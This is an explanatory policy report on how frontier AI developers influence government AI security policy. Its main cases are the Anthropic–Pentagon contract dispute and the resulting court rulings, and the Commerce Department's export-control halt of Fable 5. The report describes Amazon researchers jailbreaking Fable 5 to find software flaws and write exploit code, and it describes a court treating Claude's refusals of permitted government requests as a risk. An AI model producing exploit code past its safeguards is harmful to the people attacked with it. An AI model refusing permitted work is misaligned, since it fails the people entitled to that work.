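# How AI developers influence government policy on AI security

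## What developers supply to governments and how influence can be shown

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks in almost any field. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Governments want to use these models for defence, finding software flaws and everyday office work. They also worry that attackers could use the models to find flaws, and that their knowledge of biology might help someone make a weapon. For both reasons, officials deal with the developers, which have their own interests in rules, contracts and testing.

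AI security policy covers what a state buys and on what conditions, which models it examines before public release, and which threats it spends money to counter.

### Why governments do not build their own

The main obstacle is cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projected that, if trends continued, a single frontier training run (the computation that produces a model) would soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. Public budgets for AI security are far smaller. The US government's testing body gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which is 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar run. Its British counterpart gets about £66 million a year, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*. Both bodies test models rather than build them, so the comparison only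 gives a sense of scale.

Money would not solve this either. *The government has no business in AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that engineers are as scarce as the hardware and harder to replace. Lockwood writes in a set of working notes, *government's role in AI*, that a 50-megawatt computing site sounds big to a government but ordinary to a company, and that companies choose sites for space, power and cooling, while governments must also weigh politics. The United States runs public computing programmes for researchers, but the legal-policy site Lawfare found that nearly all of them are too small even for the needs of large universities.

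Public models are still possible. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes many countries building their own cloud computing, datasets and advanced models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle-sized powers pool their early training work and bet on research directions that do not depend on matching the leaders' scale. A decent public model may be enough for a lot of government work, but it does not help an official who needs to know whether a company's newest model is dangerous, because only the company has that model.

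### The public bodies involved

In the United States:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Until autumn 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name fits a presidential order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which made "super intelligence" the administration's term for AI.
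- The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy from the White House. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.
- The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, buys AI for the armed forces.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and helps protect classified and military networks.
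- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cyber policy.

In Britain:

- The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models, often before launch.
- The National Cyber Security Centre leads on cyber defence. It will house a new £70 million centre for finding weaknesses in national systems, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports.
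- HM Treasury, the finance ministry, controls the money for both.

In the European Union:

- The European Commission proposes EU law, and its AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises member states on threats.

### Five things that companies supply

The most obvious thing developers supply is the model. Agencies use models for programming, analysis and paperwork, usually as a paid service that runs on someone else's computers. An agency that lost one supplier could switch to a rival, or it could run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers and accept weaker results on the hardest tasks.

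Developers also give governments access to models for testing rather than for use, so that governments can find out what the models can do. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The results AISI published on 1 December 2026 for two OpenAI models show what such access can reveal. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest cyberattack test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help, and AISI said a model had solved the test the first time the institute used it. The models ran without the usual safeguards and faced no human defenders, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026).

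Developers can also give evaluators more than permission to run a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised four private evaluators saved versions of models from partway through training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its engineers, depending on what each evaluator needs. Without special access, a testing institute could still examine the released product as a customer, but only after launch and with the safeguards on. A legislature could also pass a law that compels developers to give access.

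Companies also tell governments about threats they find. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect some encryption now in use but pose no immediate and widespread danger (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Without such warnings, the government would rely on its own mathematicians and on academics, who might find the same weakness later, possibly after an attacker had.

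Expert staff and advice are harder to see. Companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and their knowledge reaches officials through meetings, written submissions, published research and people changing jobs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats AI as a prime example of an industry in which companies know far more than their regulators. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies directly shape the evidence that policy relies on, because they do much of the research and have close ties to the academics who do the rest. Instead of relying on company advice, a government could hire its own specialists, as Britain has done at AISI, or turn to universities and non-profit groups, though some of these also have industry ties.

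Developers also supply money, which may come in kind. Britain's October 2026 budget set aside £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a laboratory. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are to add up to £200 million in model credits and access. The companies' contribution could therefore exceed the government's at face value, although it probably costs them less than that to provide. Credits are prepaid use of a company's own models, so the laboratory can spend them only with the companies that gave them. Without the credits, the Treasury could pay for the same use in cash, or the laboratory could do less.

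The public does not always know the terms on which companies supply any of this. For example, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Why a meeting, a contract or a welcome policy proves little

Political scientists have argued for decades about how to measure the influence of interest groups. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) starts from a common definition of influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and the policy outcome. Most press reports about AI companies and governments do not establish such a link.

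Meetings show that officials and developers were in contact, but not who influenced whom. On 3 December 2026, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. The officials may have pressed those dates on the companies, or the companies may have offered dates that suited them.

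A contract shows that the government wanted to buy a product and the company wanted to sell it. Either side may have set the terms, and a company can accept terms it dislikes.

A policy that pleases a company can look like evidence of the company's influence even if the government would have adopted it anyway. In its budget submission, techUK asked for more AISI funding. The budget gave AISI another £120 million, which techUK called "a welcome win". But the government had plenty of other reasons to increase the funding and might well have done so without the submission. In the months before the budget, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been at the centre of security incidents during testing. Six days before it, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times's *Britain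 pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes these events as the background to the spending.

The American record gives some support to that reading. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked US policymakers for more money and support for CAISI, but in November the Associated Press still put its budget at $10 million. Industry made similar requests in both countries and only one government provided the money, which suggests that the requests did not decide the outcome. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two governments differ in many other ways.

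It is just as easy to overlook influence that a company did have. A company that does not seem to be lobbying may have lobbied before officials wrote the first draft, or officials may have guessed what it wanted and acted without being asked. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are the leaders' own perceptions, so some of the effect could be confidence. A company that loses may also have had influence, if its lobbying prevented something worse. Influence is also hard to infer from a group's financial resources, which only weakly predicted success in a large American project, cited by Dür, that covered 98 policy issues.

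### Five questions for each case

Dür compares three methods. Researchers can trace a decision step by step from a group's wishes to the officials' response, which tends to understate influence because private conversations leave gaps in the record. They can compare the outcome with what each group wanted, which tends to overstate it because other causes get left out. Or they can ask the people involved, but lobbyists may boast or play down their role, and officians like to say that nobody influenced them. His advice is to combine methods. For dealings between AI companies and governments, a workable combination comes down to five questions:

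1. What did the company supply?
2. On what terms, and could either side withdraw?
3. What did the company ask for, in as much detail as the record allows?
4. What did the government do, and which of the details match?
5. What would probably have happened anyway?

A company has influenced a government if it sought a change in public priorities, rules or terms that would probably not have happened without the company. The same test applies to a government that wants a company to change its conduct.

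The last question is the hardest, and the answer will nearly always be a judgement of probability. Useful evidence includes what officials had already promised, who else was asking for the same thing, and what comparable governments did where the company was absent. In the encryption case, the NSA had been urging a move to stronger standards before the latest warning, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. The companies' disclosures may therefore explain the new urgency, but they cannot explain the whole policy.

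Tarnfield, an invented company, sells a model to a country's coastguard. In January, after hackers shut a port, the transport ministry publishes a draft rule that every port must scan its software for flaws once a month. In March, Tarnfield asks the ministry for the same rule, plus a clause saying that only tools from approved suppliers count. That summer, a neighbouring country where Tarnfield sells nothing adopts monthly scans. In September, the ministry orders monthly scans but leaves out the clause, which only Tarnfield had asked for. Tarnfield got the scanning rule it wanted but did not cause it, unless it had a hand in the January draft, which would be worth checking.

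If the January draft had instead said that ports should scan their software once a year, and only Tarnfield had asked for once a month, it would be likely that the company influenced how often ports scan, but nothing else.

### Dependence and capture

Dependence is a government's inability to replace a supplier quickly without a serious loss of function. It matters for influence mainly because it weakens the government's bargaining position. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own actions shift policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. Distinguishing capture from honest persuasion requires a separate theory.

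Capture and dependence can each occur without the other. Dür describes how the Oil Companies International Maritime Forum fought a proposed European fund to compensate for oil pollution damage. The fund was never created. The EU did not rely on the forum to supply anything, so if the fund would have served the public and the forum's lobbying stopped it, this was capture without dependence. Both conditions are open to dispute. The researcher who studied the case thought the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential.

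Britain shows that a government can depend on AI developers without being captured by them. It has no major AI developer of its own, and AISI cannot test an unreleased American model without American permission. That would be true even if no company had ever asked the British government for anything. In autumn 2026, the threat to AISI's access came from the White House, which had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was confident that access would continue, but also told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

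## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits on military use written into a contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help bring AI into its work. Eight months later it declared the company a risk to national security. The two sides had disagreed over whether a supplier can sell a model to the armed forces and still forbid some uses of it. Two federal courts have since ruled in opposite ways on the Pentagon's response, though under different laws.

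### From a contract to an ultimatum

Much of the public record comes from a lawsuit in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), begins with mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

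Claude Gov came with a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do with the model. It was looser than the policy for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means that weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

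In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", which would let the department and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up. Officials can lawfully gather many scattered records about people, which mattered less when a person had to read them all. A model could put the records together for millions of people, and no legislature has considered whether to allow this.

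The Pentagon worried about control. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, because it made the limits less absolute. For a military planner, it is arguably worse than a flat ban, because permission for an operation might depend on reaching someone at the company.

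On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press began to report on the talks. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

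These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using and the second that it is too important to do without. Both make sense, however, as ways to pressure a supplier.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ban and the two designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this covered even a contractor that used Claude only for civilian customers.

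The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, immediately suspended Claude on its AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. The formal designation came on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. On 5 March (6 March in the appeals court's account), the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

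Hegseth used two statutes, and the difference between them accounts for much of what followed.

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252**, which Congress passed in 2010, deals with the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to committees of Congress. Pentagon regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.
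- **41 U.S.C. § 4713**, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a wider definition. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The government must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, and it must consider less restrictive measures.

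Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used statute. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the first designation and the wider bans, and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the second designation.

### Judge Lin: punishment for speaking

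Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech.

The legal test requires that the company engaged in protected speech, that the response was harsh enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the second requirement. On the first, it argued that Anthropic had merely taken a position in a negotiation. Lin answered that bargaining can involve speech on matters of public concern, and that Amodei had explained his reasons to the public as well as to the Pentagon.

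Lin relied largely on the officials' own words to judge their motive. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke", and Hegseth attacked its "arrogance" and ideology. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. The memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had become unacceptable. Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had considered Anthropic a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

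The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had stayed silent. It pointed out that it had not punished the company for its years of campaigning for AI safety, and had acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin was not persuaded. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign could not explain the designation.

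This is the weaker part of her reasoning. Hegseth's ultimatum had one condition, that Anthropic accept the term, and he probably would not have designated the company on 27 February if Amodei had signed the day before. But the refusal does not explain how far the measures went. A disagreement about battlefield use gives no reason for the Federal Housing Finance Agency to stop using Claude, or for Hegseth to forbid a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The evidence of punishment is strong for those measures.

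Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the law as covering covert sabotage, which does not include openly arguing over contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Michael first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and mentioned only tampering with future updates.

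The procedure was also poor. The Pentagon kept no record of considering milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, saying they were "very close here". Lin took this as evidence that the stated security fears were a pretext.

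Anthropic lost one of its main arguments, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering the ban. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

### The D.C. Circuit: what the company does, whatever its reasons

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that on 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

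On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They started from the wording of section 4713, which says "any person" where the older law says "adversary". They read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to an Associated Press report carried in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the legal test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

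Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train future versions to decline work that the military considered necessary and permitted by contract. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges also relied on the fact that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests, and on a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

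Lin had found similar evidence weak. The refusals that the government cited to her involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Lin's question was about sabotage, which neither episode suggests. But the refusals do show that training can interfere with a legitimate public task, and that was enough for the majority.

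The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. Mondaq reports that the court found the Pentagon had not followed the statute's steps for advance notice but treated this as a harmless error. The court reasoned, in a passage quoted in Anthropic's later petition, that following those steps would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

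Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The summary describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition, but that was the majority's view, so the sentence is almost certainly missing a "not". If she is right that the definition does not cover Anthropic, the designation fails, and the court does not need to decide how far to trust Hegseth's judgment of the danger.

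There are decent textual arguments on each side. Congress chose "any person" in 2018 when an existing law already said "adversary", which suggests that it wanted something broader. However, courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, unwanted functions and the extraction of data. Telling a customer in advance what a product will not do fits poorly with those acts.

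The security argument depends partly on how much one trusts testing. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version of Claude before they use it, and an installed model does not change by itself. So they could find many unwanted refusals in advance, and keep using the old version if they did. But testing cannot cover every situation in a war, and the majority was worried about a model that stops unexpectedly during an operation.

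The ruling also reaches well beyond the case that led to it. The dispute was over two lines in a usage policy, but the majority relied heavily on how Anthropic trains Claude. If Anthropic deleted both lines, Claude would still decline some requests, as would its main competitors' models. Anthropic makes a similar point in its petition for a rehearing, arguing that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

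### What is still in force

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older statute, and neither court ruled on the designation the other reviewed.

| Measure | Basis | Status after both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Claude across the federal government | Trump's order of 27 February | Blocked by Lin |
| Ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | Blocked by Lin; the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
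| Exclusion from Pentagon national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Blocked by Lin |
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | In force |

A civilian agency can therefore use Claude. A defence contractor can use it in work for other customers. Even in Pentagon work, Mondaq advises, a contractor has to remove Claude only once a contracting officer tells it to in writing. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, and could have stopped buying it anyway.

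In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified work to other suppliers. The change took months, and the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other parts of the government moved closer to the company. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it.

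On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before the full court ("en banc"). Anthropic said in its petition that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

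*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The government has also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

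A settlement did not look close in late November. On the day of Morse's article, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Both categories are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the talks.

### What OpenAI says it agreed to

Hegseth's order of 9 January covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Google, xAI and OpenAI would face the same demand as Anthropic. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer.

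OpenAI describes limits that look much like Anthropic's. In a statement of 8 July 2026, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for "mass domestic surveillance", "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for "high-stakes automated decisions". By that wording, OpenAI secured both of the limits over which Anthropic lost its contract, as well as the one on automated decisions.

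It is hard to square this with a department that insists on all lawful uses. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The limits restate what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids. They would then cost the department nothing, and would weaken if the law or the policy changed.
- The limits go beyond the law, but the Pentagon decides what they mean. OpenAI could object to a use without being able to stop it.
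- The Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, perhaps because it needed a replacement quickly or because OpenAI had not argued with it in public.

The list alone cannot settle which is right. To "direct" a weapon might or might not include choosing targets for a person to approve, and "mass" surveillance has no obvious threshold. A contract could define these words, specify who resolves disagreements and state whether the supplier may leave if it loses a dispute, through clauses that would matter more than the bans themselves.

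Some evidence points towards the second explanation. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it, and OpenAI said in a statement that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Michael's email of 4 March also suggests that the remaining gap between Anthropic and the Pentagon was small enough to close with careful drafting. If so, OpenAI may have got similar wording but given up the final say over what it meant, which was what the Pentagon cared about most.

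Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Several technology trade associations did too, because they worried that their members, who also sell to the government, could face similar treatment.

### How much money was at stake

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic said in court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. Anthropic had enough other business to afford losing the Pentagon as a customer, which helps to explain why it refused. Hegseth's ban on contractors was a far more serious threat than cancellation because it put that other business at risk. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's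 model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

The estimate of billions is Anthropic's own. In Lin's court, the company forecast that the measures would cost it billions if all of them took effect, and her injunction stopped most of them within a month. By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that no court has awarded damages or confirmed the figure.

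The surviving designation does not seem to have deterred investors. It was in force when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum any company had raised in a listing, according to Adevărul. The company might have raised more without the designation, but the result suggests that Anthropic can withstand exclusion from Pentagon work as long as the wider bans stay blocked.

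### Who should decide

The case for the Pentagon rests on democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut off funds, but neither has comparable power over Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* puts the argument well. The institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that Lin was right to review the case and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But it objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If a handful of developers all refused the same use, they would in effect be making defence policy.

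One argument for Anthropic is that both parties must agree to a sale. Another is that a manufacturer would be reckless to sell a product for use in conditions where it knows the product fails, and Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. The second argument is weaker for the surveillance limit, because that limit rests on a judgment about what the law should forbid as well as on what Claude can do. Still, nobody has to sell a service for a purpose they think is wrong, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

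These principles can coexist. The Pentagon can insist on all lawful uses, Anthropic can refuse, and the two can stop working together, which is roughly what Amodei offered. The principles conflict when a company wants to keep the contract and a continuing say in how the customer uses the product, and the December remark about real-time permission moved Anthropic towards that position. They also conflict when a government wants to punish a supplier for refusing, and the ban on contractors' unrelated business is a clear example.

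Anthropic also had less power than the word "veto" suggests. The Pentagon used Claude under those limits for about two years, which was real influence, since according to Hegseth no other supplier had raised the same concerns. But Anthropic could not detect a breach, and when the Pentagon objected to the limits, the company lost both the work and the limits. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic achieved more, since the company gave up most of its restrictions in the talks, although the threats in February did not make it give up the last two.

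A statute could settle the matter with more authority than either side's contract. Congress, which is also elected, could set how much human control a weapon needs or how far agencies may use AI to combine records about Americans. "All lawful uses" would then include those limits automatically, for every supplier. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Until such a law passes, a contract with that phrase leaves most of the choice to the department that wants to use the model.

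## The halt to Fable 5 and the question of who decides on release

No federal law requires an American company to get permission before it releases an AI model. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market for more than two weeks. This dispute was about whether Anthropic could offer a model to anybody, while the Pentagon dispute had been about what one customer could do with Claude.

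Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

### How an export control stopped a model at home

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

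American export law can treat giving a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Lutnick applied this idea to the use of a model over the internet, even though users receive only the model's answers. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

Anthropic therefore had to know every user's nationality, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check this in real time. It switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns businesses that had built the models into their own software that a foreign employee might be using one indirectly.

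The order's legal basis is doubtful. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown notes that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to the whole world. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The controls lasted only 18 days, which left a court little time to rule while they were in force.

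### The weakness that Amazon reported

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly phoned the administration about it the day before the order, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The government was concerned that the method gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, Gold reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

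Anthropic thought the weakness was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said that the flaws it had seen were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It did not mention the code showing how to exploit a flaw until its post of 30 June, when it reported that every model it had tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

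These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had an interest in the result. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing institute, agreed that the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". On this evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the particular technique. The order may still have been reasonable, since officials had to act on what they knew on 12 June.

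A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) offers a possible reason. American officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over its contract, says the company refused to withdraw a jailbroken model (one whose safeguards users can get around) and was under export controls within two hours. The administration also said Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*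 (2026). Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Both accounts could be true. A company may well decline to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a vague warning by phone, and an official may well see that as stonewalling.

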